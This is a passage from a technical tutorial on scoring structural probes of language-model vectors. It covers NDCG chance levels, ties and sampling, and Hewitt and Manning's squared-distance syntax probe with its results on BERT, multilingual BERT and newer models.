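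The two neighbours can occupy ten pairs of ranks. The dot product's order gives the fifth best pair, so it scores higher than half of all random orders. It scores below their mean because the four pairs that include rank 1 all have an NDCG of at least 0.85, which pulls up the average. The lowest possible NDCG is 0.50, when both neighbours come last.

The version of the discount also matters. Under Järvelin and Kekäläinen's formula with base 2, the dot product scores 0.82 and random orders average 0.71, so the same ranking is above chance. These results are weak evidence about whether the dot product works, because they come from one query with five candidates. But the same disagreement between scores will appear in averages over thousands of nodes, so researchers should choose a score before seeing the results. AUC is suited to testing whether neighbours are generally closer than other nodes.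 Precision or NDCG with a short cutoff is better for testing whether one could redraw the graph from the nearest few nodes.

### How chance depends on the list and the cutoff

De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AssayBench*, derive the average for random orders in general. Their lists contain genes, which language models rank by how strongly they expect each one to affect a cell, but the argument is the one above. If S(k) is the sum of the discounts at the first k ranks, then for a node with R neighbours among N candidates and binary relevance

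chance NDCG@k = (R/N) × S(k) / S(min(k, R))

For graded relevance, the average gain over all candidates replaces R/N, and the ideal DCG@k replaces S(min(k, R)). When the cutoff is no greater than the number of neighbours, the two sums cancel and chance is simply R/N, the same as for precision. Over a full list it can be much higher:

| Neighbours | Candidates | Chance, full list | Chance, cutoff 10 |
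|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.12 | 0.00001 |

With 10 neighbours among 1,000 candidates, an NDCG of 0.27 is therefore no better than chance when scored over the full list, but impressive at a cutoff of 10. This is because the logarithmic discount reduces a neighbour's contribution slowly with rank. A neighbour at rank 500 still contributes 0.11, and many such small contributions add up in a random order.

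A short cutoff ignores near misses. Suppose a probe places a node's ten neighbours at ranks 41 to 50 out of 1,000. Precision and NDCG at 10 are both zero. Over the full list, NDCG is 0.40, well above the 0.27 for chance, and AUC is 0.96. The vectors clearly contain information about the graph, though drawing edges to the ten nearest nodes would get every edge wrong. In search, a cutoff of 10 is common because the first page of results used to hold ten hits, as *Direct Optimization of Ranking Measures* notes. That reason doesn't apply to graphs, where the number of neighbours is a more natural cutoff.

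Sentence length also affects the score. In the table, a word with two neighbours has a chance level of 0.56 among 10 other words and 0.37 among 30. If one collection of text has shorter sentences than another, its NDCG over full lists will tend to be higher even if the model encodes grammar equally well in both.

Normalizing by the ideal DCG doesn't fix this. *DyNA-Mixer* (2026), which predicts how strongly nodes in a changing network will interact, justifies the division on the ground that it allows comparison across query nodes with different distributions of affinities. It does make the best score 1 for every node, but the chance level still varies. De Brouwer and colleagues argue that raw NDCG isn't comparable across lists for this reason, and rescale it:

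adjusted NDCG = (NDCG − chance) / (1 − chance)

A perfect order still scores 1, and random orders now average 0. The dot product in the example scores (0.693 − 0.723) / (1 − 0.723) = −0.11. One version of De Brouwer and colleagues' formula sets negative scores to zero, which would be a mistake in a structural probe that averages over many nodes. Random orders of the five candidates would then average 0.27 instead of 0, because negative scores would no longer offset positive ones.

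### Very long lists

Wang et al. (2013) proved in *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* that standard NDCG approaches 1 for every ranking method as the list grows, even if the method ranks candidates at random or from worst to best. The result holds when a fixed share of candidates is relevant, the candidates are independent random draws, and NDCG is computed without a cutoff.

The reason is again the slow logarithm. In a list of N candidates, nearly all ranks have a discount close to 1/log₂ N. If a share p is relevant, the ideal order puts those pN candidates at the top, where most of the discounts are close to 1/log₂(pN). The ratio between a bad order and the ideal one is therefore roughly

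log(pN) / log N = 1 + log p / log N

which tends to 1 because log p stays the same while log N grows. Convergence is slow. When 1 per cent of candidates are relevant, random orders average 0.27 with a thousand candidates, 0.54 with a hundred thousand and 0.69 with ten million. At ten million, the worst possible order scores about 0.64.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless defend standard NDCG. They argue that a good measure needs "consistent distinguishability", meaning that if two ranking methods differ substantially, the same one should score higher on almost all sufficiently large datasets. They prove that standard NDCG has this property under a smoothness condition on how relevance varies along each ranking, although the gap between the two scores may become tiny. They also tested two trained ranking methods and a random one on 40 search queries with up to 5,000 documents each. The three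 NDCG curves nearly coincided but were clearly separate on an enlarged scale.

A steeper discount would spread the scores out, but it can make them unreliable. With a discount of r^(−β), where r is the rank and β is between 0 and 1, the scores of different methods usually approach different limits as the list grows. If the discount falls substantially faster than 1/r, the top few candidates determine the score no matter how long the list is, and the measure loses consistent distinguishability. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with a discount of 2^(−r), the random method scored about as well as the trained ones.

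A fixed cutoff has the same weakness, so they recommend letting k grow with the list. If k is a constant fraction of the list, the discount no longer affects the score in the limit as the list grows. NDCG@k then approaches the precision of the top k if there are at least k relevant candidates, and otherwise the share of relevant candidates that are in the top k. A fixed cutoff is less of a concern for a structural probe, because averaging over many query nodes reduces the noise from any one list.

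The theorem doesn't apply to most large graphs, because it assumes that the number of relevant candidates grows in proportion to the list. A node in a social network or citation graph gains neighbours more slowly than the graph gains nodes. The table shows that with ten neighbours per node, the chance level falls as the graph grows. The theorem is more relevant to dense graphs, such as one that joins every pair of image patches in the same object, and to graded relevance that gives most nodes some credit. In these cases, a score of 0.95 may mean very little, and a researcher should use a cutoff or subtract chance.

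### Ties and nodes without neighbours

Two candidates may tie in similarity to the query, for example because the network stores its numbers at low precision or because a token appears twice. Software often breaks ties by input order, so if all five candidates in the example had identical vectors, the ranking would get a perfect score whenever P and R came first in the input.

*Who is the root in a syntactic dependency structure?* (2025) uses DCG to score guesses at the root word of a sentence, and gives tied words their average rank. This removes the dependence on input order but introduces a small bias, because the discount is not linear in rank. For five tied candidates, the average rank is 3, with a discount of 0.5, so the two neighbours have a DCG of 1 and an NDCG of 0.61. That is below the chance level of 0.72, even though a tie contains no information about which candidates are neighbours.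 Averaging the discounts of the tied ranks, instead of the ranks themselves, gives exactly the chance level.

If a node has no neighbours, both DCG and ideal DCG are zero and NDCG is undefined. De Brouwer and colleagues set the score to zero. This lowers the average for reasons unrelated to the vectors. In a graph where a fifth of the nodes are isolated, a perfect probe would score 0.80. Setting the score to 1 would inflate the average. Leaving these nodes out is better, as long as the researcher reports how many there were. A node joined to every candidate is equally uninformative, because any order gives it a score of 1.

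### Averaging over nodes

Most studies compute NDCG for each node and average the results. Järvelin and Kekäläinen also describe dividing the average DCG by the average ideal DCG, which gives more weight to nodes with many neighbours. If one node has a single neighbour and an NDCG of 1, and another has ten neighbours and an NDCG of 0.5, the first method gives 0.75 and the second gives 0.59.

An average NDCG can hide a failure on one kind of node. Tadić, Becker and Neville (2024), in *Node Similarities under Random Projections*, studied a graph of nearly three million Wikipedia pages. They represented each page by its row in the table of links, compressed the rows to 256 numbers with a random matrix, and used NDCG at 10 to check whether the compressed vectors still ranked pages by how many links they shared. Dot products of the compressed rows scored 0.90 for pages with many links (typically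 about 39) but only 0.33 for pages with very few (typically one). Dividing each row by its number of links before compressing it raised the score for pages with few links to above 0.99 but lowered the score for pages with many links to 0.60. Cosine similarity worked for both groups, scoring 0.90 for pages with many links and above 0.99 for pages with few. An average over all pages would have shown that the dot product did worse than cosine, but not which pages it ranked poorly for.

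Tadić and colleagues checked this by reporting results separately for nodes with many neighbours and nodes with few. The same split would suit the artist graph that Korzeniowski and colleagues used, because its artists have 11.4 connections on average, but a quarter have three or fewer and the most connected tenth have at least 27.

The uncertainty of the average is harder to estimate than the average itself, because the lists of different nodes use the same vectors. A single badly placed vector, such as a hub, can damage many lists, so treating the nodes as independent will make the error bars too narrow. It is better to shuffle which vector belongs to which node, recompute the average, and repeat this many times. The mean of the shuffled scores will match the formula for chance, and their spread shows how far the average could differ from chance if the vectors were uninformative.

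### Sampling the candidates

Ranking every node against every other takes a lot of computation in a large graph, so researchers often rank only a sample, which makes the task easier. In the earlier case, ten neighbours were at ranks 41 to 50 out of 1,000, behind forty non-neighbours. If the researcher keeps all ten neighbours but only a random 90 of the 990 other nodes, about four of those forty remain, and the neighbours move up to around ranks 5 to 14. NDCG over the full list rises from 0.40 to about 0.67, and NDCG at 10 rises from zero to about 0.44, though the vectors haven't changed. The chance levels also rise, to 0.46 and 0.10, but subtracting them doesn't restore the original scores. AUC stays at about 0.96, because randomly sampling non-neighbours doesn't change the expected share of correctly ordered pairs.

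Sampling can also remove neighbours. Tadić and colleagues scored 900 sampled pages against one another. Korzeniowski and colleagues used only the 1,767 artists in their test set, a tenth of the total, as candidates and correct answers. If that split was random, an artist with seven connections (the median) had about a 48 per cent chance of having none of them in the test set. Results like these are for a graph with some neighbours missing, so they aren't comparable with results for the full graph.

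### What a ranking leaves out

NDCG depends only on the order of the nodes. In the example, the distances from Q to its neighbours P and R are 0.14 and 0.36, and the nearest other node, T, is at 1.41. If R were at 1.40, the score would still be 1, though a small disturbance could reverse the order of R and T. Dirichlet energy, which adds up squared distances across the edges of a graph, does change with these distances.

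Each node has its own list, so a single distance threshold may fail to recover the graph even when the average NDCG is perfect. Non-neighbours in a crowded region may be closer together than true neighbours are elsewhere. The lists also don't have to be consistent with a tree, which is one reason studies of syntax usually report UUAS.

NDCG also ignores the direction of edges if relevance comes from an undirected graph. In a dependency tree, for example, "chef" and "was" count as neighbours, and the score is the same whichever one depends on the other. Counting only a word's dependents as relevant would help test whether a bilinear probe captures direction, but a distance probe can't capture it because distance is symmetric.

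Rank correlation between path distance and vector distance over all pairs of nodes tests the whole layout. For example, twelve nodes in a chain might have vectors spaced evenly around a circle, so that the two ends of the chain are next to each other. The ten inner nodes have their true neighbours at the top of their lists, so each has an NDCG of 1. At each end, the one true neighbour ties with a false one, which gives an NDCG of 0.82. The average NDCG is 0.97, but the Spearman rank correlation over all 66 pairs is only 0.68, because nodes near opposite ends of the chain are far too close together.

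If every node in a long chain is a few steps out of place, the correlation can stay high while NDCG falls. Most pairs are far apart, so their order hardly changes, but many true neighbours drop out of the top ranks. A high correlation therefore suggests that the overall shape is right, while a high NDCG suggests that the immediate neighbourhoods are right. Studies of syntax often average Spearman correlations within each sentence instead of pooling all pairs.

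Overlap between sets of nearest neighbours is simpler than either. For each node, *Node Embeddings via Neighbor Embeddings* (2025) takes as many nearest vectors as the node has neighbours in the graph and computes the share that are true neighbours, then averages this share over nodes. In the example this is precision at 2, which is 0.50 for the dot product. Its chance level is R/N for each node, so it is easier to interpret than NDCG, but it gives no credit for a neighbour that just misses the cutoff.

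Researchers face the same choice between local and global scores when they compare the vectors of two networks. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) tested 24 such measures in *ReSi*. One of them, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of nearest neighbours that two sets share by the number that appear in either. The dot product's top two, S and P, and the true neighbours, P and R, have a Jaccard similarity of 1/3. Another measure, representational similarity analysis, correlates the two networks' similarities across all pairs. Either measure can score a structural probe if similarities from a known graph replace those from one of the networks.

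No single number covers both, so it makes sense to report several. *T-TExTS (Teaching Text Expansion for Teacher Scaffolding)* (2025), which uses vectors from a graph of literary works to recommend texts to teachers, reports NDCG at 10, reciprocal rank, AUC, and the share of cases in which the correct text appears in the top k.

### What to report with an NDCG score

The blog post *flavors of ndcg* (2024) complains that every team defines NDCG slightly differently, especially the ideal DCG. In the example, the dot product's DCG at a cutoff of 2 is 0.63. Dividing by the ideal DCG for all candidates gives a score of 0.39. Some software instead computes the ideal by re-sorting only the two candidates that the method ranked highest. P is the only neighbour among them, so the ideal is 1 and the score is 0.63. Järvelin and Kekäläinen based the ideal on all relevant documents, and the ideal for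 a structural probe should likewise include all neighbours in the candidate set. Otherwise, a probe that finds only one of ten neighbours and ranks it first gets a perfect score.

A reader needs to know how the researcher derived relevance from the graph, which gain, discount and cutoff they used, and which nodes went into the ideal DCG. The reader also needs to know the size of the candidate set, any sampling, and the distribution of neighbours per node. The report should also say how the researcher handled ties and isolated nodes, how they averaged the scores, and what a random order would score under the same rules. For the dot product in the example, the report would be "one query, all five other nodes as candidates, two neighbours, binary relevance, discount 1/log₂(rank + 1), no cutoff, ideal DCG from both neighbours, no ties; NDCG 0.69, chance 0.72".

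## The learned distance probe for syntax trees

Hewitt and Manning's distance probe learns which directions in the word vectors to count when measuring the distance between two words, whereas a raw comparison counts all directions equally. In 2019 it recovered about four-fifths of the edges of English dependency trees from BERT, which had not been trained on trees. Many later studies of syntax have reused or modified the probe.

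### Fitting the map

Let hᵢ be the activation for word i at some layer, with m entries. The probe's only parameters are those of a matrix B with k rows and m columns, which turns hᵢ into a vector Bhᵢ with k entries. The predicted path distance between words i and j is

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = (hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀ BᵀB (hᵢ − hⱼ)

The probe uses the same matrix B for every pair of words in every sentence. The right-hand side shows that the probe can also be seen as a new distance measure on the original space. If we write A for BᵀB, the probe replaces the dot product xᵀy with the inner product xᵀAy. If A is the identity matrix, the result is the raw squared distance. Rotating the output of B changes neither A nor any distance, so a single row of B has no meaning on its own. If k is less than m, B maps some nonzero differences between vectors to 0, so two different vectors can have a distance of 0.

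Training adjusts B by gradient descent and leaves the network alone. The quantity to minimise is

Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ | d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

where s runs over the training sentences, |s| is the number of words in s, and d(i, j) is the path distance in the hand-parsed tree. A sentence has |s|² ordered pairs of words, so without the division a 40-word sentence would count about 13 times as much as the 11-word chef sentence. Because the error is absolute and not squared, a miss of 4 edges costs twice as much as a miss of 2, instead of four times as much.

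Most of this error comes from the many pairs of words that aren't neighbours. Hewitt and Manning deliberately trained the probe on distances across the whole sentence instead of training it to pick out each word's head (the word it depends on). Linguists disagree about some heads, such as whether a preposition or its noun heads a phrase like "to the store", and these decisions change the distances less.

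The method has hardly changed since. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* trains a 64-row B with the same absolute error on a treebank in the Universal Dependencies format. It standardizes the activations first, which matters less here than when comparing activations directly, because B can rescale any dimension itself. Standardizing may help training find a good map, but it doesn't increase the range of maps the probe can represent.

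### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because doing so gave better results, but they left open why. Coenen, Reif and colleagues gave a geometric explanation in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019). Squared Euclidean distance can exactly reproduce the distances between nodes in any tree, but unsquared distance can do so only if the tree doesn't branch.

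In the chef sentence, "chef" has three neighbours: "the", "ran" and "was". Each is one edge from "chef" and two edges from the other two. If ordinary distances matched these numbers, "the" and "ran" would be 2 apart and each would be 1 from "chef", so "chef" would have to be at their midpoint. By the same reasoning, "chef" would also be at the midpoint between "the" and "was". But then "ran" and "was" would be at the same point, when they should be 2 apart. Adding dimensions doesn't help, and every tree with a branch contains this pattern, so ordinary distance works only for chains.

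Using squared distance removes the conflict. For example, "chef" can go at (0, 0, 0), "the" at (1, 0, 0), "ran" at (0, 1, 0) and "was" at (0, 0, 1). Each neighbour is then at a squared distance of 1 from "chef", and any two neighbours are at a squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2 by Pythagoras's theorem.

The same construction works for any tree. Each edge has its own vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. The root is at the origin, and every other word is at its head's position plus the vector for the edge between them. Moving from one word to another then means adding or subtracting the vector for each edge on the path. Because these vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the squared distance between the two words equals the number of edges on the path, which is the path distance. The path from "was" to "store" has four edges, so the squared distance is 4 and the ordinary distance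 is 2.

One could also try raising the distance to some other power p. Coenen and colleagues prove that for any p below 2 there is a tree that doesn't fit. Take a centre with k leaves, each at a distance of 1 from it. Any two leaves a and b must satisfy ‖a − b‖ᵖ = 2, so for p below 2 they must be more than √2 apart. But among any k points at a distance of 1 from a centre, some pair is at most √(2 + 2/(k − 1)) apart, and this bound approaches √2 as k grows. So p = 1 fails with three leaves, p = 1.5 with five, and p = 1.9 with 28. Powers above 2 work for every tree, by a theorem that Isaac Schoenberg published in 1937, but Coenen and colleagues know of no simple description of the resulting layouts.

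The vectors for the edges can even be random. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so a word's position could be its head's position plus a random vector of length about 1. If the entries of these vectors come from a normal distribution with variance 1/D in D dimensions, the squared distance between words n edges apart averages n, with a standard deviation of n√(2/D). Coenen and colleagues give a different formula for the spread, but this one follows from the variance of a sum of squares. For words four edges apart, the standard deviation is 0.18 in 1,024 dimensions and 0.71 in 64. A network could therefore build an approximate tree using only local information, by adding something from each word's head to the word's own vector, though Coenen and colleagues don't show that BERT does this.

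Coenen and colleagues compared BERT with the ideal layout, using layer 16 of BERT-large and Hewitt and Manning's trained B. Every edge in the ideal layout has a squared length of 1, but the average squared lengths for different grammatical relations ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5. Prepositions were also closer than expected to words they related to, even without an edge between them. Coenen and colleagues suggest that BERT's vectors hold some quantitative information about syntax beyond the plain tree. The same geometry can represent a weighted tree, with a perpendicular vector of length √w for each edge of weight w. Noise could also explain the long edges, because random differences between vectors increase squared distances on average, and the proportional increase is largest when the true distance is short.

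Squared distance can violate the triangle inequality, which is its one drawback. The squared distances from "the" to "chef" and from "chef" to "ran" are each 1, and they add up to the squared distance of 2 from "the" to "ran". With imperfect predictions, the sum can be less than the direct distance. Taking the square root of every prediction restores a proper distance without changing the order of the pairs, so the probe's tree and rank correlations stay the same.

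### From distances to a tree

None of the predicted distances is exact, so they don't give the tree's edges directly. Hewitt and Manning instead compute a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words without a loop and has the smallest total distance. Prim's algorithm finds it by starting from any word and repeatedly adding the shortest link between a word in the tree and a word outside it.

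Suppose a probe predicts these squared distances for four words of the chef sentence:

| Pair | Predicted | True |
|---|---|---|
| the – chef | 0.8 | 1 |
| chef – ran | 1.2 | 1 |
| the – ran | 1.7 | 2 |
| chef – was | 1.9 | 1 |
| ran – was | 2.4 | 2 |
| the – was | 2.6 | 2 |

Starting from "was", the shortest link is to "chef", at 1.9. The next is from "chef" to "the", at 0.8, and the last is from "chef" to "ran", at 1.2. The tree is correct even though every distance is wrong. A fixed threshold would fail here, because any cutoff high enough to include the link from "chef" to "was" also includes the false link from "the" to "ran".

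*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) points out that the algorithm uses only the order of the distances. Doubling every predicted distance, for example, would give the same tree but a much larger training error. The algorithm also returns a full tree whether or not the vectors contain one. For a sentence of n words, a tree with the words placed at random recovers, on average, 2/n of the true edges, or 18 per cent for the chef sentence.

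### The depth probe

Since distances can't show which of two linked words is the head, Hewitt and Manning train a second matrix, B, to predict each word's depth, the number of edges between it and the root. The predicted depth is the squared length ‖Bhᵢ‖², and training minimises the absolute error averaged over the words in the sentence. In the chef sentence, "was" has depth 0, "chef" has depth 1 and "store" has depth 4.

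In the perpendicular layout described above, a word's squared length equals its depth because the root is at the origin. A distance probe doesn't guarantee this, since shifting all the words by the same vector changes their lengths but not the distances between them. The depth probe adds a test of whether one linear map brings the roots of different sentences close to the origin and puts deeper words farther out.

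With both probes, one can take the shallower word of each linked pair as the head. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) instead combines the distances and depths using the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm, which finds the best directed tree. Either way, the edges have no labels. Zhou (2026), in *Probing for Structural Representations in Language Models*, gives the example "The cat chases the mouse". "Cat" and "mouse" both have depth 1 and are both one edge from "chases", so the probes can't show which is the subject. Other probes add labels.

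### Measuring recovery

The UUAS is the share of true edges that the minimum spanning tree recovers, ignoring punctuation. Each predicted tree has as many edges as the true one, so a probe can't raise its score by predicting extra edges.

A useful baseline is a chain that links each word to the next. In the chef sentence, the chain gets seven of the ten edges right, including "the – chef", "ran – to" and "of – food", for a UUAS of 70 per cent. It misses "chef – was", the edge a reader most needs to understand who was out of food.

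The Spearman rank correlation penalizes this mistake more heavily. For each word, Hewitt and Manning correlate the order of the predicted distances to the other words with the order of the true ones. The chain places "store" and the second "the" among the closest words to "was", but they are the farthest from it in the tree, and the correlation for "was" is −0.29. Hewitt and Manning average the correlations over sentences of each length, then average the results for lengths from 5 to 50 words so that each length counts equally. The length limits exclude very short, simple sentences and rare, very long ones.

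The depth probe has two scores of its own. Root accuracy is the share of sentences in which the word with the smallest predicted depth is the true root. A Spearman correlation compares the order of all the words by predicted depth with their order by true depth.

### The results in 2019

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested the probes on the Penn Treebank, using BERT-base, BERT-large and ELMo. ELMo is an older language model built from recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a running state as they go. They developed their hypotheses on models like ELMo, then applied the same probes to BERT. Because they averaged the vectors of each word's pieces, they regard BERT's scores as a lower bound.

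They also needed vectors that would be useful for parsing but couldn't contain a parse. The first four rows of the table give the results for these baselines:

| Vectors | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Root accuracy (%) | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of adjacent words | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Weighted average of nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
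| Random recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

ELMo's vectors without context depend only on a word's spelling, not its position, so a probe can't find a sentence's tree in them, and its UUAS is well below the chain's. A probe can still identify the root from them in over half of sentences, presumably because the root is usually a verb and many verbs are recognisable from their spelling. The weighted average mixes in the other words' vectors, halving the weight with each word further away, which brings the UUAS slightly above the chain's.

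The random recurrent layer is the most informative comparison. It matches ELMo's trained layer in size and input word vectors, but its weights are random. A probe on this layer reaches a UUAS of 59.8 from word identity and untrained mixing of context alone. Hewitt and Manning found that its trees were mostly simple variations on the chain. Training the layer adds 17 points, so most of ELMo's advantage over the chain comes from what the model learned.

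The gap shows that a linear map can't learn to parse from just any informative set of vectors. We would need further controls to tell how much of the tree was in the vectors and how much the probe learned from the parsed sentences it was trained on.

The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* examines trees predicted from layer 16 of BERT-large for sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The trees contain mistakes that no parser would make, such as attaching "the" to a verb, but the subject and verb stay close together, even when the verb has the wrong, plural form. The probe therefore isn't simply matching singular verbs with singular nouns. A handful of sentences can only illustrate this, and the post leaves a full study to others.

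### How many dimensions the tree needs

The number of rows in B, k, limits the rank of the map, the number of independent directions that can affect the distance. Hewitt and Manning trained probes with different values of k and found that UUAS stopped improving once k reached about 64 or 128, though the models' vectors have 768 or 1,024 entries. For BERT-large, a 64-row matrix has 65,536 parameters, compared with about a million for a square one.

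A low rank makes the claim about the model more specific, because it places the tree in a small part of the space. It also limits how much the probe can learn by itself. But a rank that is too low would lower the score even if the vectors contained a perfect tree.

The three models needed about the same rank, which Hewitt and Manning found curious. The squared-distance argument may explain this. An exact layout needs one perpendicular direction per edge, so a sentence of n words needs n − 1 dimensions. A rank of 64 is enough for any single sentence of up to 65 words, regardless of the model. If sentence length sets the requirement, models with very different designs would level off at similar ranks. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same directions have to work for every sentence, and an approximate layout can use fewer dimensions.

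### One map for several languages

In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) asked whether a model trained on many languages represents their syntax trees in the same part of its space. Multilingual BERT has the same design as BERT-base but was trained on text in 104 languages. The researchers trained distance probes on Universal Dependencies treebanks for eleven of these languages and tested some of the probes on languages they hadn't been trained on.

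For the untrained baseline, they kept the model's token and position vectors but replaced the weights of its attention layers with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The table gives the UUAS for five of the languages and the average for all eleven:

| Language | Chain | Untrained layers | Probe trained on the same language | Probe trained on the other ten | Probe trained on all eleven |
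|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.5 | 57.4 | 80.1 | 68.9 | 75.9 |
| Czech | 45.4 | 57.3 | 83.7 | 77.8 | 82.5 |
| French | 46.4 | 61.2 | 81.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| Arabic | 57.1 | 49.8 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 72.0 |
| Chinese | 44.2 | 41.1 | 66.3 | 51.3 | 57.8 |
| Average of eleven | 47.9 | 52.9 | 76.8 | 70.4 | 74.1 |

Probes trained and tested on the same language beat the better of the two baselines by 22 points on average. A probe trained only on other languages kept about 70 per cent of that advantage. This is good evidence of a shared layout, but the amount of sharing varies by language. The probe trained on the other ten languages kept about 85 per cent of the advantage for Arabic but only a third for Chinese.

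Chi and colleagues also compared the maps directly by measuring the angles between the subspaces learned by different languages' probes. Probes tended to transfer better between languages whose subspaces were separated by smaller angles, with an average rank correlation of 0.78 for UUAS.

A map shared across languages might still depend on those languages having the same word order. To check this, researchers trained probes on languages that nearly always put adjectives before nouns, such as English and German, and tested them on French, which uses both orders. The probes recovered 86 per cent of the links for French adjectives that follow their noun and 84 per cent for those that precede it. Probes trained on languages with the opposite order also did about equally well on both kinds of French adjective, so the map doesn't seem to depend on the adjective's position.

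Subtracting each dependent's transformed vector from its head's gave differences that formed clusters. These largely matched the labels in Universal Dependencies, such as subject and adjectival modifier, even though the probe had received no labels. In the ideal layout, every edge of a sentence has its own direction, so grouping edges by type makes the distances somewhat less accurate. For example, the chef sentence has two edges between "the" and a noun. If both pointed in the same direction, they would cancel along the path from one "the" to the other, and the squared distance would be 3 instead of 5.

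### The order in which a tree forms

In most models, the UUAS rises through the early layers, peaks near the middle and then falls. The best layer was 7 of 12 in BERT-base, 15 of 24 in BERT-large, and 7 or 8 of 12 in multilingual BERT. A single score per layer doesn't show whether the whole tree appears at once or some parts appear in earlier layers than others.

*Derivational Probing* (2025) separates the macro-structure, which is the edges between the root verb and its direct dependents, from the micro-structures, which are the edges inside the subject, the object and other phrases. In "The concert caused a major stir", the edge between "concert" and "caused" is macro, and the edge between "the" and "concert" is micro.

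At each layer ℓ, the method trains a distance probe on a weighted average of the activations from layer 0 to layer ℓ, with learned weights. It then computes the UUAS separately for each group of edges. If S(ℓ) is the score at layer ℓ, the expected layer is

E = Σ ℓ × (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ − 1)) / Σ (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ − 1))

which is the average layer weighted by how much the score improved there. If a score rises by 0.2 at layer 1 and by 0.3 at layer 4, and doesn't change elsewhere, the expected layer is (0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 4) / 0.5 = 2.8. Because the average includes all earlier layers, the score doesn't fall in the later ones. The expected layer thus indicates when information first becomes available, but not whether it is still there at the end.

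The study used 50,000 automatically parsed single-clause sentences from Wikipedia. In BERT-base and BERT-large, the macro-structure had the highest expected layer for all four sentence types, so the trees formed from the bottom up. In GPT-2, the two kinds of structure had similar expected layers.

The distance between words in a sentence could explain part of the result for BERT. Links inside a phrase usually join adjacent or nearly adjacent words, while the root verb may be far from the main noun of its subject. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* finds that deeper layers are better at recovering links between distant words. A model that connected nearby words first and distant ones later would appear to build trees from the bottom up, even if it treated macro and micro links alike. Comparing macro and micro links of equal length would help separate the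 two explanations.

*Derivational Probing* also tests whether the timing affects the model's grammar. The test sentences had a noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", and the model had to give this version a higher probability than the one with "avoids". In BERT-base's errors, the macro-structure tended to form too early, while in BERT-large's it tended to form too late. The paper infers that there is a best time for connecting the subject to the verb. The evidence for this is weak, because BERT-base made only 16 errors in 1,000 sentences and BERT-large made 17, and the two models showed opposite patterns.

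The same probe can show when different kinds of structure emerge during a model's training. *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) tests for structure other than syntax by replacing parse-tree distance with other distances. According to Zhou's summary, the distance between two speech sounds depends on how differently a speaker articulates them, and the distance between two word meanings is the path length in WordNet, a database that arranges words under more general ones. In the speech model Wav2Vec 2.0, structure among sounds emerged first, then word meaning, then syntax. Children learn in a similar order, but the model needed 100 to 10,000 times as much data. The result for word meaning is less certain because control models trained on French, music or environmental sounds scored about as well as the English one, so the probe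 may have been detecting acoustic similarities between words.

### Scores on later models

BERT and ELMo are now mainly of historical interest. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained distance probes on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo. They used a rank of 256 and automatic Universal Dependencies parses of the Penn Treebank. To reduce the influence of word meaning, they subtracted each word's initial vector from its activation at every later layer.

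The best layer was in the first half of the network for most of these models. The best probes' UUAS ranged from roughly 65 to 80 per cent across the models on a set of grammatical test sentences, with a similar range on the Penn Treebank. Larger and newer models therefore didn't clearly surpass BERT-large's 82.5, although the different tree format and training set-up prevent an exact comparison. Zhou describes a direct comparison, using an extended version of the probe, in which BERT-large did better than the much larger Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

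One likely reason is that BERT reads the whole sentence at once, while Llama and Mistral read from left to right. When Llama and Mistral compute the vector for "chef", they haven't yet reached "was", so only the vector for "was" can reflect the link between the two words. Such a model may have a lower UUAS because of this restriction, even if it handles grammar just as well.

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the distance probe's UUAS is related to grammatical ability using BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs, one grammatical and one not. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Across the 32 models, UUAS explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, and the relationship wasn't statistically significant. Overall accuracy ranged only from about 78 to 86 per cent, so there was little variation to explain. Even so, a model's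 UUAS is a poor predictor of how well it judges grammar.

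## Probes that add direction, labels or a different geometry

A distance probe can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", because distances don't show which word in a linked pair is the head or which relation (such as subject or object) links the two. Some later probes recover the head, the relation or both. Others are still trained to predict the undirected tree, but use a different geometry.

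### Bilinear scores

One way to recover direction is to give up distance and score ordered pairs. A bilinear probe learns a square matrix W and gives the pair x, y the score

xᵀWy = Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ xᵢ yⱼ

Each weight Wᵢⱼ sets how much entry i of x counts in combination with entry j of y. If W has the form BᵀB, the score is (Bx)·(By), an ordinary dot product after a learned map. The distance probe uses the same matrix, since

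‖B(x − y)‖² = xᵀWx + yᵀWy − 2xᵀWy

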